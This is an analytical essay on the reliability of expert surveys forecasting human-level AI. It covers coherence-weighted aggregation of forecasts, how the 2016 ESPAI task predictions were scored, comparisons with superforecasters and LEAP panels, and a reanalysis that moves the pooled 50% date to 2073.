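Christopher Karvetski and colleagues tested this in *Probabilistic Coherence Weighting for Optimizing Expert Forecasts* (2013). In one of their data sets, 58 psychology students gave probabilities for four related statements on each of 60 general-knowledge topics. For example, the statements might be that Neil Armstrong was the first man on the moon, that he was not, that Buzz Aldrin was, and that one or the other was. The probabilities for Armstrong and for Aldrin should add up to the probability for "one or the other". Correcting inconsistencies in the answers and giving more weight to students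 whose answers were more consistent improved accuracy by up to 30% over a plain average.

Part of that gain came from the correction. Collins, Mandel and colleagues, in *The Wisdom of the Coherent*, separated the two by correcting everyone's answers first and only then comparing weighted with unweighted averages. They measured each person's incoherence as the distance ι between her answers p and the nearest coherent answers y:

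ι = √Σ(p − y)²

One formula gives a forecaster the weight e^(−βι), where ι measures the forecaster's incoherence and β, which the analyst chooses, sets how steeply the weight falls as ι rises. In 1,000 simulated groups for each combination of settings, weighting reduced the average error on the general-knowledge questions by up to 21.4%.

That figure may somewhat overstate the benefit of attending to coherence. Collins and colleagues scored answers by plain differences, which rewards exaggeration, and they note that heavy weighting tended to select people who were both coherent and certain. But the earlier 30% figure was based on squared error, so the scoring method alone doesn't explain the benefit.

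In the largest test, *Aggregating Large Sets of Probabilistic Forecasts by Weighted Coherent Adjustment* (Wang, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2011) weighted nearly half a million probabilities that around 16,000 people had given for events connected with the 2008 US presidential election. The weighted method produced significantly more accurate pooled forecasts than the same method without weights. But the weights depended on both forecasters' incoherence and their distance from the consensus, so we can't credit the whole improvement to coherence.

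A critic of ESPAI who wants to discount inconsistent researchers has to choose a value for β. If a single researcher had answered 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL, her ι would be √0.039, or about 0.2. She would keep 82% of the weight of a coherent colleague with β = 1, 14% with β = 10, and practically nothing with β = 100. Collins and colleagues could compare these settings because they knew the right answers, and the best setting differed between tasks. Nobody can yet score HLMI forecasts to find the best setting for them, so her inconsistency is compatible with nearly any discount.

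### Why consistency goes with knowledge, when it does

Someone who knows that Armstrong was the first person on the moon will write 100% for him, 0% for Aldrin and 100% for "one or the other". Her answers are coherent because they are correct, even if she has never heard of the rules of probability. To be coherent, someone who is guessing has to remember her earlier guesses and make the new ones fit. This is why Collins and colleagues think that coherence can identify the people who know the answer.

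Two of their results support this explanation. First, weighting worked better when students answered the related statements far apart, with all the other topics in between, than when they answered them in a row. A guesser can easily make adjacent numbers add up, so consistency between adjacent answers is weak evidence of knowledge. Second, a student's coherence on the other 59 topics was a poor guide to her accuracy on the 60th. Weighting by it brought small improvements when the statements were far apart and almost none when they were together. Incoherence on a topic was mainly a sign that the student didn't know that topic, so the experiment gives little support to the idea that some people are "inconsistent forecasters" whom one should distrust in general.

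The explanation requires that some people know the answer, so it gives the critics less support than it first seems to, even though the inconsistencies in ESPAI concern HLMI itself. Nobody knows when HLMI will arrive in the way that people know who first walked on the moon, so no group of respondents would give consistent answers simply because they are right. An AI researcher could have excellent grounds for thinking that HLMI is a few decades off and still give a different probability curve each time they were asked.

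Coherence can also matter when reaching the right answer requires correct reasoning with probabilities. Collins and colleagues gave 2,858 participants some facts about two species of turtle and the genes they carry, then asked them to work out the remaining probabilities, which could be calculated exactly from those facts. Weighting answers by coherence reduced the error by up to 38%. Coherence on one part of the task also helped predict accuracy on the other, as one would expect, since both parts required the same rule.

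Collins and colleagues expect real forecasting to involve both knowledge and reasoning. Forecasting HLMI does take some reasoning of this sort, such as combining the chances that several obstacles will be overcome in time. But the turtle task gave participants every number they needed. Forecasting HLMI is hard because nobody has the equivalent numbers, and a respondent who correctly combines bad guesses still gets a bad forecast.

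Some participants in the turtle experiments were coherent but inaccurate. Four answered 50% to every question, which made their answers perfectly consistent but wrong by about 25 percentage points on average. Weighting heavily by coherence gave these participants more influence, and in larger groups this made the pooled answer slightly worse. People can also be coherent because they are certain of something false. In ESPAI, a respondent who gives the same date for every milestone would pass most tests of consistency, and so would one who answers 0% throughout because she doesn't take the subject seriously.

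### Studies that found no link

In earlier studies from the 1980s and 1990s, George Wright and colleagues compared the coherence and accuracy of people with different levels of expertise on several tasks. They found no consistent correlation and concluded that differences in coherence might not predict differences in accuracy.

Collins and colleagues dispute this because the studies were too small to detect a moderate correlation reliably and measured accuracy and coherence differently. The accuracy score counted errors in either direction, while the coherence score let opposite errors cancel. A person whose probabilities added up to 120% on one question and 80% on another would have scored as perfectly coherent. Later studies, including one on forecasts of the 2011 baseball championship, did find correlations.

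Both objections are reasonable, and together with the later results they make it hard to believe that incoherence and inaccuracy are unrelated. But the early studies still aren't evidence for a link. If incoherent people were usually much worse forecasters, even small studies with a clumsy measure would probably have shown it. Overall, the evidence suggests a real relation that is stronger on some tasks than others, and too weak to tell you much about a given person.

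### Superforecasters and the length of a question

Another approach is to test whether forecasters known to be accurate are also consistent. Superforecasters are people who finished in the top 2% for accuracy in a large geopolitical forecasting tournament. They also did better than other forecasters on tests of logical coherence, according to Collins and colleagues' account of work by Barbara Mellers and her co-authors.

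One of Mellers's experiments is more like the wording comparisons in ESPAI. Philip Tetlock, who ran the forecasting project with her, describes the experiment in *Superforecasting*, his 2015 book with Dan Gardner. Some forecasters estimated the chance that Bashar al-Assad's regime in Syria would fall within three months, and others the chance that it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters gave nearly the same answer for both periods, 40% for three months and 41% for six, while superforecasters said 15% and 24%.

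Suppose for simplicity that the risk is the same in each three-month period. If p is the chance for the first period, the chance for both together is

1 − (1 − p)²

For p = 15% this gives 28%, not far from the superforecasters' 24%. For p = 40% it gives 64%, but the ordinary forecasters said 41%. The superforecasters also gave lower probabilities, and Assad stayed in power until December 2024, so in this case the more consistent group was more accurate.

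As in ESPAI, different people saw different versions, so the result is some evidence that groups of good forecasters are less affected by how a question is asked. But it concerns only one kind of inconsistency. Nobody appears to have given superforecasters the same long-range question in both the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats to see whether their forecasts change.

AI researchers do respond to time spans, since the median probability they gave for HLMI rose with each later date. But each person saw all three dates on one form, which made it easy to give rising numbers. Mellers's test was harder, and to repeat it, AI Impacts would have to ask one random group only about 10 years and another only about 20.

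The fact that superforecasters are more consistent also does not show that consistent people are usually very accurate. If superforecasters were twice as likely as everyone else to pass some test of consistency, passing it would raise a person's chance of being a superforecaster from 2% to just under 4%. The result would be some evidence of accuracy, but too weak to justify a large discount.

Research on training gives another estimate of how much faulty reasoning reduces accuracy. *Developing expert political judgment* (2016) reports on four years of forecasting tournaments in which some participants took a course on common errors of judgment. The course lasted less than an hour and improved their Brier scores by 6% to 11%. That improvement is similar in size to the gains from correction, though it doesn't isolate the effect of incoherence because the course covered more than coherence.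 AI researchers without such training may well be less accurate by a similar amount on short-range questions.

It is uncertain whether the link between consistency and accuracy holds for questions about the 2040s. Even five years is a long time in this literature. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015) describes earlier forecasts that looked up to five years ahead from 1988, on questions such as whether apartheid would end peacefully or Mikhail Gorbachev would lose power. The experts often struggled to beat simple statistical models or even chance. If nobody can forecast well at a given distance, consistent forecasters will be no more accurate than inconsistent ones.

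### One person's noise and everyone's error

The studies so far mostly concern individuals, whereas the critics' target is an average. Suppose each respondent's error has two parts, an error s that everyone who saw the same question shares and an error of her own, which varies independently from person to person with standard deviation σ. The expected squared error of an average over n people is then

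s² + σ² / n

The second term shrinks as more people answer, and the first does not.

In 2023, about 70% of the answers to "what is the chance of HLMI within 20 years?" lay between 4% and 75%, which corresponds to a standard deviation of roughly 34 percentage points. About 850 people were in the half of the survey that got this question, so individual variation contributes an error of about 34 / √850, or just over one point, to their average answer. But the difference in answer format separates the averages of the two halves by about 20 points.

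If researchers contradict themselves in all directions, the contradictions add to σ but barely reduce the accuracy of the average. For example, in *Citizen Forecasts of the 2008 U.S. Presidential Election*, Miller, Wang and colleagues surveyed more than 19,000 people about the results in each state. Supporters of each candidate overestimated his chances, but the two biases balanced out, and the group as a whole outperformed the prediction market Intrade.

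Those biases cancelled because they pointed in opposite directions, whereas an answer format pushes everyone who receives it in the same direction. Giving more weight to coherent respondents wouldn't remove that push, because a person can be consistent within one format and still give later dates than she would have given in the other. For the same reason, AI Impacts' practice of dropping answers whose probabilities fall over time removes individual mistakes but not the format effect.

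Mixing formats can help, but only if the true date lies between the dates they produce. If HLMI arrives in 2048, one format's date of 2040 will be eight years early, the other's date of 2057 will be nine years late, and the combined date of 2047 will be one year early. If HLMI arrives in 2032, both formats' dates will be too late, and the combined date will be off by 15 years. That is still closer than the worse format, which will be off by 25.

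So the experimental research supports a weaker premise than the critics need. Incoherent individuals are somewhat less accurate on questions that can be scored, so an analyst combining forecasts does well to give coherent forecasters more weight. But the research doesn't show how much to discount a whole panel relative to some other source. Weighting by coherence also doesn't detect or correct ESPAI's main problem, a shift shared by everyone who received the same form.

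The survey's data could be used to test whether AI researchers who give inconsistent answers are also less accurate. People who answered the HLMI question also gave dates for about four narrower tasks, in the same format. HLMI covers every task, so no respondent should give HLMI a higher chance by a certain year than she gives any ordinary task by that year. An analyst could use the published answers to calculate each respondent's ι. He would have to leave out tasks that no human worker can yet do, such as solving a famous open problem in mathematics, and people who gave the same answer to everything. The forecast dates for some tasks have since passed, so he could then check whether the incoherent respondents predicted those tasks less accurately than their colleagues did.

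## What happened to predictions that can be checked

In 2016 AI Impacts also asked researchers about 32 narrow tasks. Grace and colleagues report that respondents expected 20 of them to be feasible within ten years. Those ten years ended in mid-2026, so these predictions can now be checked.

Comparing these predictions with what happened is difficult because the survey defines a task as feasible once a leading, well-funded lab could achieve it in less than a year, even if no lab wants to try. A public demonstration shows that a task is feasible, but if there hasn't been one, the task may be too hard or labs may have had other priorities.

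If a forecaster's 50% dates are well calibrated, about half of the events happen before their dates and half after. One robot arriving after its date is therefore weak evidence that the forecasts were wrong, and the tasks have to be judged as a group.

### Nine tasks

The table lists six tasks from the 2016 wave and three that the survey team added in 2023. The dates for the 2016 tasks are the published number of years added to summer 2016. Grace and colleagues show the dates for the 2023 tasks in a chart but state only limits in the text, so the table gives limits for those tasks.

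| Task | Wave | 50% date | What happened | Room for dispute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2016 | 2020 | The program Pluribus beat professionals at six-player hold'em in 2019 | Large: it never played a big tournament |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee | 2016 | 2022 | Not by 2022; robots in demonstrations in 2024 and 2025 were slower than people | Small |
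| Beat the best StarCraft II players using video of the screen | 2016 | 2022 | AlphaStar reached the top league in 2019, but with data from the game instead of video | Large |
| Write simple Python code, such as quicksort | 2016 | 2024 | OpenAI's Codex could do it in 2021 | Small |
| Write a school history essay that earns a high grade | 2016 | 2026 | GPT-4 could probably do it in 2023 | Moderate |
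| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2016 | 2050 | DeepSeek reported 118 of 120 points on a past exam in 2025 | Moderate |
| Build a payment-processing site from scratch | 2023 | By 2028 | Coding agents could probably do it by 2025 | Large: no standard test exists |
| Find and patch a security flaw in popular open-source software | 2023 | By 2033 | Autonomous systems did so in the final of a US government contest in 2025 | Moderate |
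| Replicate a machine-learning paper | 2023 | After 2033 | Unsettled: agents have replicated parts of papers | Large |

Each date predicted in 2016 is based on answers from a few dozen people (24 for the StarCraft task, 30 for the laundry task and 45 for the Putnam task), so a different sample could easily have moved any one date by a year or more.

Whether the essay prediction has come true depends heavily on who grades the essay. In the comments on *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, a reader gave an essay by GPT-3.5, an earlier model than GPT-4, "a 5 - maybe a 6", just short of a high grade. The post's author replied that he thought GPT-4 met the standard, but that he hadn't looked into it in depth. DeepSeek's model took the Putnam exam after the problems were public and without the contestants' time limit, but its score was still far above the best human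 result of 90.

The 2022 and 2023 surveys asked about every 2016 task again, whether or not Grace and colleagues thought AI had achieved it. The resulting dates for tasks that AI had already mastered can't be scored, because every gamma curve starts at zero on the day of the survey and an average of such curves can only reach 50% after that day. The method therefore had to give a future date for simple Python code in October 2023, though programmers had been getting such code from Codex for two years.

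### Too late or too early?

The Python code took about five years instead of eight, the essay about seven instead of nearly ten, and the Putnam result less than ten instead of 34. These examples don't establish that the researchers' dates are generally too late, because some of the forecasts could not yet have been shown to be too early. The Putnam forecast can't be shown to be too early until 2050, and the same is true of the three 2023 tasks until their forecast dates. The tasks settled so far will therefore mostly be ones achieved earlier than forecast, even if the forecasts are unbiased.

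A fairer test uses only the 20 tasks with 50% dates within ten years, all of which have passed. Ten of the tasks involve language or code, five are games, two need robot hands, two involve recognising images, and one is learning to sort long lists of numbers. If all the language, code and image tasks count as done and none of the others do, the total is 12 of 20.

The 2016 forecasts imply that about 12 of the 20 tasks should have been achieved within ten years. Their 50% dates average about 7.65 years, and a gamma curve with k = 1.5 that reaches 50% at that point reaches 62% at ten years. The tally of tasks actually achieved is rough, because a strict judge would remove one or two of the language tasks and a lenient one would add poker. But it gives no sign that the 2016 dates for near-term tasks were too late or too early overall.

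The forecasting errors differed by subject. Language and coding milestones arrived earlier than predicted, and robotics milestones later. Game milestones also seem to be late, though they are the hardest to judge because so much depends on the definition of "feasible". After AlphaStar, the leading labs largely turned from games to language models, and a well-funded lab might have been able to beat the best StarCraft players from video if it had spent a year on it. Laundry folding is a clearer miss, because several companies were trying hard to build robots that could do it.

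### Were the probabilities calibrated?

The only systematic scoring of the 2016 tasks dates from early 2023, just before GPT-4 was released. In *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, Levermore (2023) used the median answers of the respondents who had given dates for fixed probabilities. To allow for the "less than a year" in the definition, he checked which forecasts fell within five and a half years of the survey. He counted a task as met only if a lab had performed it publicly.

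The median respondents gave one task a chance above 90% of being feasible by then, seven tasks a chance between 50% and 89%, and the other 24 less than 50%. Levermore estimated that these forecasts implied about nine expected successes. He judged that ten tasks had been achieved, and was 90% confident that the true number was between 7 and 15.

He also computed an average Brier score of 0.19. Answering at random would have scored 0.33, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The score worsened to about 0.27 when he assumed that every respondent had expected every task to take 1.5 times as long, and it was almost as bad when he made every task arrive 1.5 times sooner. Lengthening the timelines by a factor of 1.2 gave 0.25, and shortening them by the same factor gave 0.21. All four changes worsened the score, and the small shift towards earlier dates worsened it least.

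These baselines flatter the researchers. A better rival is someone with a fair idea of how fast AI moves in general but no idea which tasks are easier. This person expects nine or so successes and gives each of the 32 tasks a 29% chance. With ten successes, her score is

(10 × 0.71² + 22 × 0.29²) / 32 ≈ 0.215

The researchers beat her by a small margin, which nearly disappears in another version of Levermore's post, where their score is 0.21 instead of 0.19. Levermore's method penalises them somewhat, since he rounded most forecasts down to the nearest probability on the form. But most of their advantage over a coin flip came from getting the overall pace right.

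With so few tasks, the score is also sensitive to individual outcomes. If the ten successes had included a task that respondents gave a 10% chance in place of one they gave 50%, the score would have been 0.025 worse, which is about the difference between the two versions of the post.

Thirty-two tasks would still be a respectable test if they were independent, but they are not. Large language models made the essays, the Python code and the factual questions possible at about the same time. If these models had come five years later, all of those forecasts would have looked too optimistic.

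The effect on the evidence can be calculated. Suppose each of n tasks has the same chance p of happening, and the correlation between any two of them is ρ. The variance of the number that happen is

n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ]

With n = 32, p = 0.3 and no correlation, the standard deviation is 2.6 tasks, so a calibrated group would expect between about 4 and 15 successes. With a correlation of 0.3, the term in square brackets is 10.3 and the standard deviation rises to 8.3. Anything from 0 to 25 successes would then be compatible with good calibration, so observing ten is very little evidence about calibration. The 32 tasks provide about as much information about the overall level as three independent tasks (32 / 10.3). The value of 0.3 is only a guess, but even a correlation of 0.1 would make the 32 tasks equivalent to about eight independent ones.

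The result is also limited to one question format. Levermore scored only the fixed-probabilities answers, because the other form asked for probabilities at fixed years and the earliest was ten years away. In a sample of ten tasks, he found that respondents given fixed years were more pessimistic about five, equally optimistic about three and more optimistic about two. For example, half of the respondents asked for a date gave AI an even chance of writing a top-40 song within ten years, while the median ten-year probability among those given fixed years was 27.5%. The ten-year mark passed in the summer of 2026, so an analyst could now score both formats on the same tasks. That would give the first direct evidence from AI forecasts about which format deserves more trust.

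### Was the order right?

The order in which tasks are achieved is less sensitive than their dates to the general pace of progress, because a surprise that brings every task forward leaves the order unchanged. Five of the 2016 tasks in the table can be ranked with reasonable confidence. Respondents expected poker first, then laundry, Python code, the essay and the Putnam. The actual order was poker, Python, the essay and the Putnam, with laundry apparently still not achieved when DeepSeek announced its Putnam result. Respondents put seven of the ten pairs of tasks in the right order, while guessing would get five right on average. All three errors came from placing laundry too early in the order.

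Respondents predicted the order of milestones much better than the time between them. They put 24 years between AI writing a good school essay and AI getting a top Putnam score, but the actual gap was less than three years. HLMI forecasts require the same kind of judgment, because respondents have to estimate how many years lie between the tasks AI can do and the hardest tasks people do.

Levermore's test of order covers all the tasks. He shuffled the forecasts among them at random and got a Brier score of 0.31, much worse than the real 0.19. But he shuffled them only once, and the result was worse than the average shuffle would give. After his rounding, the forecasts were 10% for 24 tasks, 50% for seven and 90% for one, which would score about 0.27 on average over every possible shuffle. The real forecasts still did clearly better than that, so researchers did know something about which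 tasks would come sooner. However, Levermore found the same pattern of mistakes as in the table, with progress faster than expected in text and coding and slower in games and robotics.

### Experts, superforecasters and the public

How good this record is depends on how others would have done. The survey team had earlier tried such questions on workers from Mechanical Turk, an online job site. But Levermore had only the researchers' forecasts to score, so the comparison has to come from other questions.

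The largest set of checkable predictions comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025) scores the tournament's 169 participants on 38 questions settled by mid-2025. Overall, superforecasters and subject experts did equally well.

Both groups underestimated AI progress, and the superforecasters underestimated it more. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* reports that language models scored significantly higher than participants had expected on three tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from dozens of subjects) and QuALITY (questions about long texts). According to *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, participants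 stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before ChatGPT came out.

On the questions closest to the subject, subject knowledge was more useful than proven forecasting skill. This weakens the case for shifting weight from AI researchers to proven forecasters. But the three tests all measure language models, so their results are also correlated and amount to little more than one surprise.

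Participants in the tournament also forecast when advanced AI would arrive. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* gives a median of 2060 for the superforecasters and 2046 for the domain experts. The superforecasters, who had underestimated AI progress more, thus gave the later date. This is only weak evidence for the earlier date, because there were just nine domain experts.

Those nine are not much like ESPAI's respondents either. Tournament participants had to write down their reasons and had an incentive to be accurate. Because long-range questions take decades to resolve, the tournament used "reciprocal scoring" for them, which rewards people for predicting what other skilled forecasters will say. The experts' better record on AI shows how well some informed people can forecast when they have time and an incentive. Researchers answering a survey in 15 minutes may not do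 as well.

FRI's later panel, LEAP, includes AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In a survey that began on 20 April 2026, it asked about a measure by the research group METR: the length of software task, in hours of human expert work, that an AI model completes 80% of the time. The best model then stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives these median forecasts:

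| Group | Longest task by the end of 2026 | Year when AI can do eight-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, which reached 3 hours and 6 minutes. That passed the public's forecast for the whole year after only 18 days. The median forecasts of the experts and superforecasters were still slightly higher than the new figure, but the record can only rise, and more than seven months of the year remained. Those medians imply that the length doubles about every seven months, and this one model accounted for nearly all of the growth they predicted.

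One model on one benchmark is weak evidence for ranking the groups, especially as the experts and superforecasters were only six minutes apart. But the forecasts again underestimated the pace of progress. The superforecasters, who in 2022 had expected the slowest AI progress, now expected AI to handle eight-hour tasks two years sooner than the experts did. The groups' general attitudes to AI in 2022 were therefore not a lasting guide to whom to trust.

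### What the jump in 2023 says about skill

How forecasters change their minds is also evidence, and it is available long before HLMI is. Between the 2022 and 2023 waves, the HLMI date moved by 13 years, while the dates for the 32 shared tasks moved by only a year on average. At first sight, this looks like a panicked reaction to ChatGPT.

Much of the contrast arises because a distant date has more room to move. Measured from 2023, the HLMI date went from 37 years away to 24, so the remaining wait shrank to 65% of its former length. If researchers had concluded that all of AI was moving faster by the same factor, a task seven years away would have come forward by 2.4 years. The tasks came forward by an average of one year, less than half of that, so HLMI did move proportionally more than the tasks, but by far less than the 13-to-1 ratio of the shifts in years.

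Tasks that AI had already mastered also lower the average shift, because forecasts for them could not move any earlier. Other tasks had little to do with the year's AI news. If researchers were updating sensibly on language models, their forecasts about language should have moved most and those about games and robots least.

Grace and colleagues compared how many years respondents in the two waves predicted it would take to reach a 50% chance. They used only respondents who were given fixed probabilities and asked for years, and averaged the answers after leaving out extreme ones. About 1.2 years of any reduction is due to the time between the surveys.

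| Forecast | Reduction in the wait, in years | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Automating the work of AI researchers | 21.8 | 0.007 |
| Writing a bestselling novel or story | 6.1 | 0.004 |
| Answering questions that have no definite answer | 5.0 | 0.03 |
| Transcribing speech in noise | 2.7 | 0.01 |
| Folding laundry | 0.7 | 0.71 |
| Proving publishable theorems | −0.1 | 0.99 |
| Assembling LEGO | −0.4 | 0.69 |

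Seven of the 32 tasks had a p-value below 0.05, and five of those seven involve language. None would remain significant after a strict correction for testing 32 tasks at once, so the pattern across tasks is better evidence than any single result. That pattern is consistent with the researchers having noticed what language models could do. The theorems are an informative exception, because the researchers did not yet see chatbots as a step towards mathematics, and the Putnam result came two years later.

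A changed sample is a less likely explanation. Respondents from the old and newly added conferences agreed closely on HLMI and on the shared tasks, with dates within seven months of each other for all but two tasks. But ChatGPT may have made enthusiasts at the old conferences more willing to open the invitation, and comparing conferences would not reveal that.

To tell overreaction from sensible updating, one has to look at what forecasters did next. If P₁ is the probability a forecaster gives an event today and P₂ the one she will give next year, then for a rational forecaster

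E[P₂] = P₁

where E stands for what she expects on average. If she expected to be more confident next year, she should be more confident now. People who overreact break this rule in a recognisable way, because their next revision tends to undo part of the last one. People who underreact keep moving in the same direction as the old news slowly sinks in.

After the 2023 jump, the HLMI date moved another five years earlier by December 2024. This counts against the jump having been an overreaction and is compatible with researchers having updated too slowly. But one further revision can't establish a pattern, and news during 2024 may have justified the change. Between 2016 and 2022, the date moved by only one year while the technology behind ChatGPT was being invented, so if researchers failed to update, it was probably then.

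Over that longer period, most of the near-term dates slipped. Of the 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare with the 2016 wave, 15 had later dates in the new surveys. Some slippage is reasonable, since a person who expected robots to fold laundry by 2022 has to pick a later year if 2022 passes and robots still can't do it.

LEAP can follow the same people over time, which ESPAI mostly can't. Twice between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, 264 experts and superforecasters rated how much AI will matter by 2040, using a ten-step scale where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. The experts' average rose by 0.2 steps and the superforecasters' by 0.4. Evidently, a panel's answers can shift in the same direction as ESPAI's even when its members stay the same.

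### Which way to correct the HLMI date

Near-term forecasts about language, code and mathematics have been too late, in both ESPAI and FRI's tournament, while those about robots have been too early. This suggests that forecasts need different corrections for different kinds of work. For human-level AI that covers only desk work, which is how LEAP defines it, the record supports a date earlier than the one researchers give.

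The correction is less obvious for HLMI because HLMI includes physical work. It arrives only when machines have mastered every task, so its date is the date of the last task. A researcher who expects software to match people at every desk job by 2040 and robots to match them at every manual job by 2047 would put HLMI at 2047. Learning that the software will be ready in 2030 wouldn't change that date unless better software also speeds up the robots, but learning that the robots will be five years late would move it to 2052. The record includes both early software and late robots. Since software does help to design and control robots, a shift towards earlier dates seems more defensible than one towards later dates, but the laundry result is a reason to keep it modest.

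Success in forecasting near-term tasks may not carry over to forecasting HLMI. Levermore looked for evidence on whether people who forecast well over a few years also forecast well over decades, and found none either way. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* lists the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, and waiting will fix this only slowly. For example, the 2016 respondents gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving by 2025, and it didn't arrive. A sceptic who had said 1% would have given that outcome a 99% probability, compared with the researchers' 90%, so the evidence favours the sceptic by a factor of only 1.1.

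Even the outcome in 2047 may be only weak evidence of whose forecast was better. Suppose a sceptic today gives HLMI a 10% chance of existing by then, and the 2023 respondents give it 50%. If HLMI exists in 2047, the result will favour the researchers by five to one. If it doesn't, the result will favour the sceptic by 1.8 to one.

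## Reanalysing the answers and choosing a weight

Anyone who consults the survey today has to decide, without knowing how its forecasts will turn out, which number to take from it and how much to adjust their own forecast in response. The familiar dates of 2047 and 2116 come from one way of processing the 2023 answers. In his 2024 reanalysis, Adamczewski processed the same answers differently and got a 50% date of 2073.

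### From 2047 to 2073

A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can pass exactly through two of a respondent's answers but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that when the answers didn't suit a gamma curve, the least-squares fit tended to match two of them and ignore the third. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it about 99.98%, which reduced the chance of it not arriving by then from 10% to about 0.02%. He informally estimated that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor.

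Least squares allows this because it treats a miss of ten percentage points as equally bad everywhere, although moving from 90% to nearly 100% is a much bigger change of opinion than moving from 50% to 60%. He recommends log loss instead, which gives each answer the penalty

−[p × log q + (1 − p) × log(1 − q)]

where p is the respondent's probability and q is the curve's. If p is 90%, the penalty grows without limit as q approaches 100%. For his final results he dropped gamma curves altogether and used more flexible ones that pass through all three answers. Their mathematics is proprietary, but he published the fitted curves so that others can check them. None of this made much difference to the aggregate forecast, and he writes that he doesn't fully understand why.

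He then pooled the answers about HLMI and FAOL, treating them as two wordings of the same question. More people had answered about HLMI, so he resampled the FAOL answers until both questions counted equally.

Finally, he combined the curves by taking the median probability for each year, whereas the survey team takes the mean. Suppose five researchers put the chance of FAOL by some early year at 1%, 2%, 5%, 60% and 95%. The mean is 33% and the median is 5%. For a much later year they might say 10%, 70%, 95%, 99% and 100%, which gives a mean of 75% and a median of 95%. A median curve therefore starts lower than a mean curve, ends higher and is steeper in between. The curves for HLMI, FAOL and all four individual occupations showed this pattern.

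Adamczewski also considered the geometric mean of the odds, which many people recommend because it gives more weight to extreme answers. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, the ordinary mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of the odds gives 3.2%. If the second forecaster says 0.1% instead, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric mean of the odds falls to 1.0%. But this method fails on the survey data, where many curves are practically at 0% or 100%, because a single zero can make the whole result zero. When he replaced everything below 10% with 10% and everything above 90% with 90%, the result was roughly the same as the ordinary mean, so the survey team's published forecast in effect already discounts its most confident respondents.

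The table compares his results with the originals. The third row, an average of the two published curves, estimates the effect of pooling without the switch to medians.

| Analysis of the 2023 answers | 20% date | 50% date | 80% date |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI alone, means | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL alone, means | 2051 | 2116 | 2843 |
| Both pooled, means | about 2036 | 2070s | after 2110 |
| Both pooled, medians (Adamczewski) | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

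Pooling moves the 50% date to the 2070s with either kind of average. The 20% and 80% dates depend much more on the switch to medians. Averaging the two original curves can't produce an 80% date before 2110, because neither curve has reached 80% by then. Yet Adamczewski has "very low" confidence that medians are an improvement. He chose them mainly for convenience, since the result is the same whether one takes the median of the probabilities for a given year or the median of the years for a given probability. His shortest suggested summary is that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103", and both dates depend heavily on the use of medians, the choice he has least confidence in.

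The change he trusts most is shading the range that contains the middle half of respondents, so that readers can't mistake a precise average for agreement. This doesn't affect any date. The range runs from a 1% to a 60% chance for 2048, and from 25% to 100% for 2103.

### One headline date or two

Part of the case for pooling is that readers tend to remember only one date. The survey team gave HLMI and FAOL equal prominence, but Adamczewski found that people who cite the results do not. He checked the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the paper on the 2023 wave. Of the seven that gave a date for human-level AI, six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both, and none gave only the FAOL date.

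Seven articles is a small sample, and Google Scholar doesn't list articles at random. But if six authors who wanted a single date had each chosen by coin toss, the chance of all six picking HLMI would have been 1 in 64. Even writers who know about the gap tend to lead with HLMI. Benjamin Todd's 2025 review for the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, *Shrinking AGI timelines* (since updated), discusses both questions but lists only the HLMI forecast in its summary table. Todd's reason is that "all tasks" seems more relevant to when AI might speed up scientific research.

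*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, the 2026 review from the research organisation RAND, reports both dates. But when it compares them, it uses an earlier survey's easier definition of HLMI, which required machines to be able to carry out only most professions. Language models drafted most of the review, and human researchers directed and checked the work.

Selective citation is the fault of the people citing, so it isn't evidence that the researchers forecast badly. But it means the "consensus" most readers have heard of, and might want to discount, is the earlier of two answers.

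The main objection to pooling is that it averages answers to two different questions. If half of a town's residents estimate when a new bridge will open to pedestrians and the other half estimate when it will open to lorries, the average isn't an estimate of either event. Adamczewski considers a more radical version of the objection, that expert opinion is undefined or unstable if it depends this much on wording. He replies that useful results require aggregation, and that scientists routinely combine things that are alike in some ways and different in others. He adds that the separate results should remain available. He also points out that the survey team merges the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities formats, so anyone who rejects all pooling across wordings has to reject the 2047 estimate too.

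That is a good answer to the radical objection but not to the objection about the bridge, because the two definitions may not describe the same event, as the two formats clearly do.

There is a better argument for pooling. A reader who doesn't know which wording brought out the researchers' real opinion can give each an even chance of being the right one. For 2048 the mean curves stand at roughly 51% for HLMI and 18% for FAOL, so her forecast is

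0.5 × 51% + 0.5 × 18% ≈ 35%

This is well above Adamczewski's 20% for the same year, because the argument supports averaging the two mean curves and gives no reason to switch to medians. The argument also doesn't require equal weights, so a reader who is 80% sure that HLMI is the better question would get 44%.

### Three ways to discount a forecast

A reader who distrusts the survey can widen the range of dates she takes from it, shift it earlier or later, or give the survey less weight relative to other sources, depending on which defect she is correcting for.

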